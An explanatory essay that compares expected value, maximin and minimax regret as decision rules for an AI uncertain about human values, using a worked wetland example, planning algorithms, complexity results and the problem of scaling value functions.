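# Expected value, maximin and minimax regret as decision rules for an AI uncertain about human values

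## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about human values?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs a standard for ranking outcomes, but its designers rarely know how to write down the right one. Under value uncertainty, the system has several candidate standards, does not know which one matches what people want, and has to act anyway. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers three well-known rules for this case. Expected value weights each standard by its probability of being right and picks the option with the best average result. Maximin picks the option whose worst result under any of the standards is least bad. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available one under each standard, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

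The standard model of this situation in AI research is the assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot share one utility function, but only the human knows it. The paper lists three principles that go back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. These principles alone don't determine how the robot should choose while it remains uncertain about what humans prefer.

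### The parts of the problem

Suppose a regional authority puts an AI in charge of a wetland. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The AI can drain the wetland fully, drain it partly, or leave it. It also has two candidate value functions, each a hypothesis about what people want that gives every outcome a number. Hypothesis F is that people care mainly about farmland, and hypothesis W is that they care mainly about wildlife.

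| Option | F (farmland) | W (wildlife) |
|---|---|---|
| Drain fully | 10 | −6 |
| Drain partly | 6 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The agent's hypothesis set contains all the candidates it considers, here just F and W. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives them before seeing new evidence, here 0.8 for F and 0.2 for W.

Sometimes an AI can choose from a table like this without a special rule. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, begin by eliminating every dominated option, meaning one that some other option at least equals in every column and beats in at least one. Few people object to that step, but it eliminates nothing here because F and W rank the three options in opposite orders. The choice therefore depends on the decision rule. Expected value selects draining the wetland fully, minimax regret selects draining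 it partly, and maximin selects leaving it alone.

Most real tasks take many steps, and the usual model for them is the Markov decision process. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five components: the situations the agent may be in, the actions available to it, the probability of each next situation given the current one and the action, a reward for each situation, and the number of steps. Without the reward, the model describes how the world works but not what is valuable. An AI that is uncertain only about values has one such world model and several candidate reward functions.

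A policy is a full plan for what the agent does in each situation it may meet. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a poker player who, before the game, writes in a notebook the choice to make in every position that could arise. For the wetland, one policy is "Survey the birds in spring, drain the northern half if there are none, otherwise stop." Each candidate value function assigns a policy a number, the total reward the policy is expected to collect according to that function, so the rows of the table can be whole policies.

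Expected value, maximin and minimax regret all start from numbers that place different values on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that utility functions neglect the possible incommensurability of human values. Anyone who thinks herons and wheat have no common measure will reject the table before any rule is applied to it, and none of the three rules provides an answer to that objection.

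### Where the uncertainty comes from

The simplest source of uncertainty is an incomplete instruction. "Improve the valley for the people who live there" is compatible with both F and W. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics. The robot scores each state $s$ by a weighted sum of measurable features, $R_w(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features and $w$ contains their weights. Learning what the human wants means finding $w$, and each admissible $w$ defines a candidate value function. Human teaching often determines some of the weights and leaves others open. Robots can now detect which features have open weights from statistical patterns in the teaching data, so a system may be able to notice gaps in the instructions it has to follow.

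Language models introduce a second source of uncertainty. Developers commonly have a model produce pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to predict the choices. They then tune the language model towards high scores. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect no more than hundreds of thousands of judgements to represent billions of users and contexts. Yet a standard reward model returns a single score for each answer, without indicating how much of it is extrapolation. *RewardUQ* (2026) studies reward models that address this by adding an upper and a lower bound to the score.

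More data would narrow such bounds but would not remove all of the uncertainty. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what the judges value, how attentive they were, and how they choose by default when they are inattentive. Votes for longer answers might come from people who value thoroughness, or from people who skim and default to length. For any candidate reward and any levels of attention, some pattern of defaults reproduces the data perfectly. Economists call this an identification problem, and solving it requires a different kind of evidence or an added assumption rather than a larger sample. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that a judge who finds two answers incomparable but must choose one may pick the other next time, and will then look irrational to the system learning from her.

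The third source is a reward that somebody wrote for one setting and the agent uses in another. A measurable reward that only approximates what people want is called a proxy reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She expects only lawns and paths, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier returns a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava.

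Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume she was more likely to write a given proxy $\tilde w$ the better the behaviour it produces in the *training* environment, as judged by her true weights $w^*$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes through the training environment when it follows the proxy, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then turns this into probabilities for the true weights. Since the training environment had no lava, a true reward that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it explain her proxy equally well. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and unsure about lava, which seems right. It still needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning as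 a separate step.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and ignorance of facts

The two columns of the wetland table stand for hypotheses about human values, but the same numbers could describe two other situations. The columns could be two groups of residents, with farmers making up four-fifths and birdwatchers one-fifth. Or everybody could want the same thing but not know whether the drained soil will bear crops, in which case the columns would be two states of the world, fertile and barren. Each rule picks the same row under all three readings, but the reasons for using that rule change.

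When the agent is uncertain about values, 0.8 is its degree of belief, and full drainage causes the −6 loss only if W is right. If the residents disagree instead, 0.8 is a share of residents, and full drainage is certain to impose that loss on the birdwatchers. Averaging then offsets some people's losses with other people's gains, which needs a moral defence that a bet on one's own beliefs does not. Asking people more questions might show whether F or W is right, but if the residents are divided, it will only measure the division more exactly. Soil samples would neither show which values are right nor settle the residents' disagreement. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) separates values from facts as welfare economists do, with values determining what counts as social welfare and the state of science determining what anyone knows about a policy's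 consequences.

Savage proposed that a group whose members share one utility function but hold different probabilities, such as a jury, choose the act that minimizes the largest loss any member assigns to it. The formula looks identical to the one for a single agent facing unknown facts. He called the likeness "really only a pun, though a fruitful one", since the symbols mean different things in the two settings. He also called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. That objection doesn't apply to a single agent comparing hypotheses, because there are no members to count.

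In another of his cases, two people compromise without learning anything. Peter is certain that 55 per cent of a large electorate voted for a measure, Paul is equally certain that 55 per cent voted against, and they must place one joint bet on the majority. If they agree to follow a random sample of 1,001 ballots, the loss each expects falls from as much as 0.5 of the stake to about 0.0008. Both can accept this arrangement although neither changes his opinion, whereas a single uncertain agent would learn from the same ballots.

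Training practice tends to combine uncertainty from limited data with variation among people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures them separately, using the spread among several networks' value estimates for the first and the spread among several people's ratings of the same action for the second. But it treats the ratings as noisy readings of a single reward and combines both spreads into one confidence-adjusted score. That is reasonable if the raters are imprecise about a shared standard, but much less so if they have different standards. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* holds that a reward model trained on pooled judgements cannot distinguish agreement from an even split. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since an even split would normally pull the two options' scores together.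 But nearly equal scores don't show whether everyone is indifferent or half the people feel strongly each way.

### A prior, or only a set

Two agents can consider the same hypotheses, F and W, and still differ in what they claim to know. One might assign 0.8 to F and 0.2 to W, while the other holds only that either might be right. Dominitz and Manski, following the economist Daniel Ellsberg, call the second condition *ambiguity* and give "deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms. A fifty-fifty prior is not ambiguity, because it assigns definite probabilities that can be used to calculate an average, as with any other prior.

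Of the three rules, only expected value uses a prior, and it can't be calculated without one. Maximin and minimax regret pick the same rows of the wetland table whether the probability is 0.8 or 0.01.

Much therefore depends on whether an agent is ever entitled to a prior over human values. Savage, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, held that anyone prepared to choose between bets already has probabilities, which those choices reveal, so the question hardly arises for an individual. But Dominitz and Manski, writing about missing data, argue that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing a prior over the possible assumptions, and that those who choose one anyway are claiming knowledge nobody has.

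Their worry also applies to values with some force, given the result about attention and defaults. If F and W predict the same human judgements, no number of those judgements will shift the 0.8 from where the designer set it. But an agent that discards probabilities altogether must take a far-fetched candidate, as long as it remains in the set, as seriously as the leading one. Savage himself allowed some middle ground, admitting that "an aura of vagueness" surrounds many judgements of probability and that he might sometimes decline to act on his own judgements.

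### Where the three rules come from

Statisticians and economists developed all three rules in the middle of the twentieth century to deal with uncertainty about facts. The statistician Abraham Wald wanted a general theory of how to make decisions with limited data, such as whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting a few. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he regarded the best average as an optimum when the experimenter knows the prior, which he thought was rare. When the prior does not exist or is unknown, he called it "reasonable" to minimise the maximum risk, which becomes maximin once losses are rewritten as values. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) traces this proposal to a 1939 paper and describes how Wald later recast it as a game against Nature, in which the experimenter acts as if Nature were trying to do the most harm.

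When Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951, he changed what the rule measures. Instead of the result of an act alone, he used the gap between that result and the best one attainable in the same state. Others called this gap "regret", but Savage preferred "loss" because he found "regret" too charged with emotion. He thought the original version untenable because it can lead a person to make the same choice whatever the evidence. Savage said that Wald had more than foreshadowed the new version, although Wald, in conversation, credited Savage.

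Savage did not recommend minimax regret as a general rule of choice. Giocoli finds that Savage defends it in the review chiefly as a compromise for groups who must act together, and also criticises it. In his 1954 book, Savage wrote that a categorical defence "seems definitely out of the question", and illustrated why with a bet. Suppose someone offers to bet you at even money that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, you would flip a coin to decide whether to accept, whereas any sensible person would simply bet against obsolescence. Savage could accept the rule where the largest possible loss was small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had grown up with.

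Expected value in its modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) derived numerical utilities for an agent who already has the probabilities. In the first half of his 1954 book, Savage showed that the probabilities need not be given. Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, and both the utilities and the probabilities can be inferred from those choices. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist Harsanyi recalled that maximin had been the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people saw what it recommended in practice, and that expected utility had since become dominant. Minimax regret kept some adherents, including Dominitz and Manski, who find it appealing that maximum regret measures the most an action can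 fall short of the best choice.

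## What does each rule choose, and how is the choice computed?

Write $V_i(a)$ for the value of option $a$ under candidate value function $i$, and $p_i$ for the prior probability of that candidate. Expected value picks the option that solves

$$\max_a \sum_i p_i V_i(a)$$

Maximin replaces the average with the lowest value:

$$\max_a \min_i V_i(a)$$

Minimax regret works with shortfalls from the best option $b$ under the same candidate:

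$$\min_a \max_i \Big[\max_b V_i(b) - V_i(a)\Big]$$

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) states the same formulas for statistical problems, with unknown states of the world in place of candidate value functions.

In the wetland example, the best option under F is full drainage, worth 10, and the best under W is leaving the wetland alone, worth 0. Subtracting each option's value from those benchmarks gives the regrets. (The wetland calculations are original, as are the other worked examples that carry no author's name.)

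| Option | Expected value | Worst value | Regret under F | Regret under W | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain fully | 6.8 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Drain partly | 4.6 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With a prior of 0.8 on F, full drainage has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-6) = 6.8$, the highest of the three options, so the expected value rule chooses it. Maximin chooses to leave the wetland alone because both kinds of drainage have a negative value under W. The 10 points that leaving it alone gives up under F don't affect this choice, and 10,000 wouldn't either. Minimax regret ranks leaving it alone last because of those 10 points, and chooses partial drainage, which falls short of the best option by at most 4 points whichever candidate is right.

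Maximizing expected value means leaving the wetland alone if the probability assigned to F is below 1/7, draining part of it if the probability is between 1/7 and 5/9, and draining all of it if the probability is above 5/9.

### Randomised choice

An agent can also choose at random. Suppose it drains fully with probability $q$ and partly with probability $1-q$. Its expected regret is $4(1-q)$ under F and $6q + (1-q) = 1 + 5q$ under W. Raising $q$ lowers the regret under F and raises it under W, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 1/3$. Both regrets are then 8/3, or about 2.67, compared with a maximum regret of 4 if the agent always drains partly.

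A lottery doesn't improve the worst case here, because any chance of drainage makes the expected value under W negative. In other problems, a lottery can help a lot under maximin. Suppose one candidate assigns 1 to the left door and 0 to the right, and the other candidate does the reverse. Either door alone has a worst case of 0, but choosing by a fair coin has an expected value of 1/2 under both candidates. Under the expected value rule, a lottery is never better than the best single option, because its value is an average of the options' values.

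The figure of 8/3 holds only before the draw. If the draw selects full drainage, the regret under W is 6, and people who care about herons may take little comfort in knowing that it could have gone differently. The guarantee means more to an authority with hundreds of similar wetlands, because it could fully drain a third of them and partly drain the rest. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, raises the practical difficulty that randomisation leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners.

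### The least favourable prior

There is a prior under which expected value would accept the lottery that minimises the largest regret. To find it, imagine a game in which Nature picks probabilities for the candidates to make the agent's expected regret as large as possible, while the agent picks an option or lottery to make it as small as possible. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that neither side gains by moving second:

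$$\min_\pi \max_i R_i(\pi) = \max_p \min_\pi \sum_i p_i R_i(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's choice, possibly randomised, and $R_i(\pi)$ is its regret under candidate $i$. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) applies the theorem in this form to an experimenter playing against Nature. Nature's best choice of $p$ is the *least favourable prior*.

If F has probability $x$, the expected regrets for full drainage, partial drainage and leaving are $6(1-x)$, $1+3x$ and $10x$. The smallest of the three is highest at $x = 5/9$, where full and partial drainage both have an expected regret of 8/3 and leaving has about 5.56. Every lottery over these options has an expected regret of at least 8/3 at that probability, so its largest regret can't be below 8/3. The mixture of one-third full and two-thirds partial drainage has a largest regret of exactly 8/3, so it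 is optimal.

It also maximises expected value at the same prior. As Lim and Park point out, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value, because the average of the benchmarks doesn't depend on what the agent does. At 5/9, full and partial drainage both average 26/9, about 2.89, so any mixture of them does too. Maximin's least favourable priors in this example are those that give F a probability of at most 1/7, which are also the priors at which leaving the wetland alone maximises expected value.

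So a minimax-regret agent that can randomise never has to choose something that expected value would reject under every prior. An agent that must pick one option outright sometimes does. Suppose partial drainage were worth 4.5 under F and −3 under W. Such an agent would still drain partly, because its largest regret would be 5.5, compared with 6 for full drainage. But tossing a coin between draining fully and not draining would be worth 5 under F and −3 under W, which is better under F and equal under W, so no prior would make partial drainage the best choice by expected value.

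Lim and Park stress that a least favourable prior depends on the rule and the available options, and needn't represent anyone's beliefs. The equivalence therefore doesn't mean that a minimax-regret agent believes F has a probability of 5/9. If partial drainage became impossible, the least favourable prior for regret would fall from 5/9 to 3/8, even though nobody had learned anything about farmland or wildlife.

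A designer also cannot obtain minimax regret just by giving an expected-value agent the least favourable prior. At that prior, 5/9, the agent is indifferent between full drainage, partial drainage and every mixture of them, so it might well drain fully, with a largest regret of 6. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that a policy optimal at the worst-case prior need not be minimax. The wetland mixture is special because it equalises the regret under F and W. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) shows that whenever neither side gains by moving second, some equalising policy is optimal for some belief.

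An agent can also use a set of priors, which is a middle course between using one prior and using none. Lim and Park describe criteria that judge each option by its worst expected value, or its worst expected regret, over such a set. These criteria reduce to expected value when the set has one member, and to maximin and minimax regret when it contains all priors. Suppose the AI is confident only that the probability of F lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst expected values are then 0.4 for full drainage, 1.8 for partial drainage and 0 for leaving, so even the maximin version chooses partial drainage. This seems a natural way to handle the vagueness that Savage admitted in judgements of probability, though someone still has to choose the bounds.

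### Why averaging does not produce caution

Expected value uses only the two candidates' averages, 6.8, 4.6 and 0. An agent certain of one value function with those values would behave identically. So would an agent that gave even odds to two candidates, one rating full drainage at 106.8 and the other at −93.2, if both rated partial drainage at 4.6 and leaving at 0. That agent would drain the wetland fully despite an even chance that doing so would be disastrous.

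So uncertainty alone doesn't make an expected-value agent cautious. Minimax regret isn't reliably cautious either. An agent using it would also drain fully in that example if it had to pick one option outright, because partial drainage could fall short of the best option by 102.2 and full drainage by only 97.8. A maximin agent would drain partly.

A bad enough possible outcome can restrain an expected-value agent by pulling down the average. With the original prior of 0.8 on F, the agent prefers partial drainage to full drainage once W rates full drainage below −17. The choice therefore depends heavily on the exact values that unlikely candidates assign. For instance, if the candidates of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot scatter the reward for lava evenly around zero, an agent maximizing their average treats lava as harmless.

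All this assumes that the agent acts without learning more about people's values. If it can learn more first, the differences between candidates matter as well as their average.

### Policies over many time steps

A task with many steps usually has too many policies to list in a table. With ten states and five actions, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Planners therefore describe a policy by its *visitation frequencies*. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with each step weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ relative to the step before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that drains in the first year and farms in every later year has a frequency of 1 for draining and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ for farming. If a candidate gives −6 for draining and 2 for each year of farming, the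 policy is worth $-6 + 18 = 12$.

In general, the value of a policy under reward function $r$ is the sum of $r(s,a)f(s,a)$ over all states and actions, or $r \cdot f$ for short. A set of frequencies belongs to a real policy if none of them is negative and the flow into every state $s'$ matches the flow out:

$$\sum_a f(s',a) = \alpha(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

where $\alpha(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there. To recover the policy, divide each action's frequency in a state by the total for that state. Randomised policies are included automatically.

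These equations are linear, and so is the value, which makes all three rules manageable when the hypothesis set is a short list. For expected value,

$$\sum_i p_i (r_i \cdot f) = \Big(\sum_i p_i r_i\Big) \cdot f$$

so the agent averages the reward functions and solves one ordinary planning problem. Grand-Clément notes that the return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the transition probabilities. The shortcut therefore works for uncertainty about values but not, in general, for uncertainty about how the world behaves.

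For maximin, Grand-Clément gives a single linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. It finds the frequencies $f$ with the highest guaranteed value $t$, subject to $t \le r_i \cdot f$ for every candidate. Minimax regret first requires solving an ordinary planning problem for each candidate to find its best attainable value $V_i^*$. A linear program then minimises the maximum regret $\delta$, subject to $V_i^* - r_i \cdot f \le \delta$ for every candidate.

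Both programs assume that the agent never sees the rewards it earns. Grand-Clément shows how much this matters using two actions and two candidate rewards, each giving 1 per step for a different action. An agent that can't see its rewards does best in the worst case by randomising evenly at every step, for an expected total of 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If it could see the first reward, it would know the right action from then on, and its expected total would be 9.5. An AI uncertain about human values usually can't see its rewards, since no sensor measures the true value of what it has done.

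### Regan and Boutilier's algorithm

Often nobody can supply a short list. A user may be able to say only that each reward lies between two bounds, which leaves infinitely many candidate value functions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009, tackled this case as part of a method for deciding which questions to ask a user about rewards. They write the problem as

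$$\min_f \max_r \max_g \; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f)$$

where $f$ is the agent's policy, $r$ is any reward function the constraints allow, and $g$ is a rival policy. An imaginary adversary picks $r$ and $g$ together to make the agent's policy look as bad as possible.

Regret is always largest at a corner of the allowed set, so it would be enough to consider only the corners. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier observe that one linear program containing every corner would give minimax regret exactly. But a set defined by separate upper and lower bounds on 50 rewards has $2^{50}$ corners, more than a quadrillion.

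Their algorithm adds corners only when needed. A *master problem* finds the policy that minimizes maximum regret against a short list of attacks, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy. A *subproblem* searches the whole allowed set for the attack that produces the most regret against that policy. If this attack produces more regret than every attack on the list, the algorithm adds it and solves the master problem again. Otherwise, the policy is optimal, and no rival can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any allowed reward.

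The algorithm takes three rounds on the wetland example. It starts with an empty list of attacks and an arbitrary policy, such as leaving the wetland alone. The adversary responds with F and full drainage, for a regret of 10. With only that attack on the list, the solution to the master problem is full drainage, with a predicted regret of 0, but the adversary responds with W and leaving the wetland alone, for a regret of 6. With both attacks on the list, the solution is a mixture of one-third full and two-thirds partial drainage, with a predicted regret of 8/3. The adversary can't find an attack with higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

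The master problem takes little computation because it is close to an ordinary planning problem. Nearly all the computation goes into the subproblem, whose objective multiplies two variables, the reward and the rival policy. Regan and Boutilier turn the subproblem into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, and they conclude that exact computation is feasible only for small problems. By comparison, they computed maximin with two linear programs.

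Two shortcuts save time. Much of the gap between the predicted and the actual regret closes in the early rounds, so a user who can tolerate some error can stop there. Replacing the yes-or-no variables with fractions is also much faster, with an average error well under 10 per cent on random problems. With fractions, each computation took less than three seconds on a server-allocation task with 90 states and ten actions. But this faster search can miss the worst attack, so the regret it reports may be too low, which would undermine the guarantee people would adopt the method for.

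Later work tries to shorten the adversary's search. The adversary only needs to consider rival policies that are optimal for at least one allowed reward function. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, list these policies by moving between neighbouring regions of reward space, and report a speed-up of orders of magnitude over the earlier method. The list can still be enormous, so Regan and Boutilier's later paper uses only part of it and bounds the resulting error, which fell well below 1 per cent of its starting value after 500 policies.

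### Why regret resists step-by-step planning

Planners normally use dynamic programming to avoid searching over whole policies. They work backwards, finding the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This works for maximin when the uncertainty at each step is independent of the uncertainty at the others, because the next state then has a single worst-case value, whatever happens at the current step.

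Regret compares the agent's whole policy with a rival policy under the same value function, so the comparison links all the time steps. Regan and Boutilier thought that splitting the calculation by time step would give the adversary too much power, because it could then use a different reward at each step.

To see how this changes the choice, suppose the authority also owns a field. This year the AI can lease it out, or hold it and plant either reeds or poplars next year. Reeds are worth 4 under every candidate. The lease is worth 3 or 6 and poplars are worth 0 or 8, with all four combinations possible.

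| Policy | Lowest value | Largest regret | Regret by separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold, then reeds | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Hold, then poplars | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Working backwards gives the right answer for maximin. Reeds have a worst-case value of 4 and poplars 0, so the agent would plant reeds. Holding the field therefore has a worst-case value of 4, compared with 3 for leasing, so the agent holds. Minimax regret also chooses to hold the field and plant reeds when it is applied to whole policies. But calculating regret separately at each step adds a loss of 2 for holding, when the lease is worth 6 and poplars are worth 0, to a loss of 4 for planting reeds, when poplars are worth 8. The agent then leases the field to avoid a total loss of 6, which is impossible because no candidate rates poplars at both 0 and 8.

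Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, nonetheless use dynamic programming. They correctly break the regret of a policy under one model into a sum of losses at each step, then let the adversary choose a model for each step. They acknowledge that this overstates regret when the uncertainties are linked, but present it as exact when they are independent. The field appears to be a counterexample to the claim of exactness, since the lease and poplar values vary independently there. For linked uncertainties, they make the adversary keep the same model for several steps at a time, which brings the estimate closer to the truth but takes more computation.

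### How hard regret is to compute

Oh and Kim cite a 2009 proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that minimax regret with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The linear program still works for a short list of candidates, because the hard cases are those where a few constraints define an enormous number of corners.

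Checking a regret guarantee can be hard too. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, study decision aids that recommend several actions and let a person choose. When the uncertainties are independent, dynamic programming can verify that every recommended choice meets a fixed minimum value. But finding a violation of a regret limit is NP-hard, even when the aid recommends only one action in each state. Song and Marrero therefore compute upper bounds, which may overstate the regret. In a study of blood-pressure treatment, these bounds were still tight enough to certify alternative treatments for 93.6 per cent of about 32 million adults, with a loss of at most 0.03 years of healthy life.

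*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even under independent uncertainty, where a policy's worst-case value can be computed in polynomial time. The paper considers uncertainty about how the world behaves, under which the worst case can lie inside the allowed range instead of at a corner. The problem is easier for a designer whose AI is uncertain only about values.

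Maximin can also be hard to compute. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits the number of states in which rewards and transition probabilities may depart from their expected values. This limit links the states, which makes it NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves a given worst-case value. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) consider the version where only rewards are uncertain and the best randomised policy is easy to compute. They show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if just one final reward can vary. A designer who rules out randomised policies because they are hard to explain may therefore need more computing time.

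### Preparing more than one policy

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study how much regret would fall if the agent prepared a few policies and chose among them later. They assume that someone identifies the true model shortly before the agent acts. Their algorithm, KAPS, divides the possible models into groups and finds one policy for each group, discarding any branch of the search that can't improve on the best answer so far. Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret on every benchmark and eliminated regret on two of them.

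KAPS also improves on earlier methods for finding a single policy. With a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 problems, while an older exact method did so on three. Lutz and colleagues prove that even the single-policy problem is NP-hard. Their proof uses models with different transition probabilities and policies that don't randomise, so it doesn't rule out the linear program for a list of candidate value functions.

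One of Lutz and colleagues' benchmarks, a machine-maintenance task, comes close to pure value uncertainty because the models differ only in what labour and materials cost. They include a baseline that plans for the average of all the models, which is expected value with equal probabilities when only rewards differ. Its largest regret was 580, 220 and 63.3 on the three sizes of the task, against 555, 203 and 59.9 for KAPS, or 4 to 9 per cent more. An expected-value agent would therefore have given up little of minimax regret's protection on this task. The difference is larger in the wetland example, where expected value at equal odds chooses partial drainage, with a largest regret of 4 against 8/3 for the best lottery.

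Engelen and colleagues also find that the largest regret falls most when a second policy is added. In a simulation of data-centre cooling, the estimate fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. Their agent isn't given the true model, so it tries the policies in turn and records the returns. After 10,000 rounds with ten policies, it had identified the best one in only about half the runs, but by then the policy it recommended was almost as good.

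For the wetland, two prepared plans would remove all regret: drain it fully if F is right and leave it alone if W is right. But someone must then say which candidate is right. Lutz and colleagues assume this information arrives on time, while Engelen and colleagues let the agent infer it from returns it can measure. An AI uncertain about human values has no such measurements unless people supply them, and comparisons between outputs may not be enough to distinguish the remaining candidates. A small set of policies is most useful when people can't write down their values in advance but can recognise the plan they prefer when they see it.

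## How much depends on the zero point and scale of each value function?

The zero point and unit of a value function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If a function $V$ represents someone's preferences over outcomes and lotteries, so does $kV + c$ for any positive number $k$ and any number $c$. An agent with a single value function would behave identically whichever version it used, but an agent with several candidates might not, because all three rules compare numbers from different candidates. Nothing in anyone's preferences shows whether losing 6 points under W is worse than losing 4 under F.

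Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem. In one of Makins's examples, a lottery winner must give money either to a malaria charity or to relatives. A moral theory with a probability of 0.4 rates the charity at 1,000 and the relatives at 10, and a theory with a probability of 0.6 rates them at 40 and 60. The charity wins on expected value, by 424 to 40. But if the second theory's numbers are multiplied by anything above 33, the relatives win, although neither theory's preferences have changed. (The threshold follows from Makins's figures, but Makins doesn't compute it.)

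### Moving the zero point

Suppose we add a constant $c_i$ to every value under candidate $i$. Expected value becomes

$$\sum_i p_i \big(V_i(a) + c_i\big) = \sum_i p_i V_i(a) + \sum_i p_i c_i$$

The last term is the same for every option, so the ranking stays as it was. Regret doesn't change at all, because the constant cancels:

$$\max_b \big[V_i(b) + c_i\big] - \big[V_i(a) + c_i\big] = \max_b V_i(b) - V_i(a)$$

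Maximin offers no such protection, because the constants can change which candidate gives an option its lowest value:

$$\min_i \big[V_i(a) + c_i\big] \neq \min_i V_i(a) + \text{constant, in general}$$

In the wetland example, adding 7 or 20 to every W value gives the following:

| Option | F | W + 7 | Worst value | W + 20 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain fully | 10 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
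| Drain partly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| Leave | 0 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With the original numbers, maximin leaves the wetland alone. Adding 7 to every value of W makes the agent drain part of the wetland, and adding 20 makes it drain all of it, even though neither change affects what the people who care about herons want. With 20 added, W never gives the lowest value, so the agent does what is best under F and ignores the herons.

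### Changing the scale

Now multiply the original W values by 20, so that they are −120, −20 and 0. The expected values become −16 for full drainage, 0.8 for partial drainage and 0 for leaving, so the expected value rule moves from full to partial drainage. The largest regrets become 120, 20 and 10, so minimax regret moves from partial drainage to leaving the wetland alone. (If it can randomise, it leaves the wetland with probability 8/13 and drains partly otherwise.)

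Maximin still selects leaving the wetland alone, but only because that option is worth 0 under W, and multiplying 0 by 20 doesn't change it. If the W values are initially 1, 6 and 7, as in the table above, multiplying them by 20 changes the maximin choice from partial to full drainage. So rescaling a value function can change the choice under all three rules.

Under expected value, a candidate's scale affects the decision in the same way as its probability. Multiplying W by 20 has the same effect as lowering the probability of F from 0.8 to 1/6. Whoever chooses the units can therefore undo any prior, and carefully estimating the 0.8 achieves little if nobody has thought about the units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", where the second would gain a millionfold influence from the choice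 of unit.

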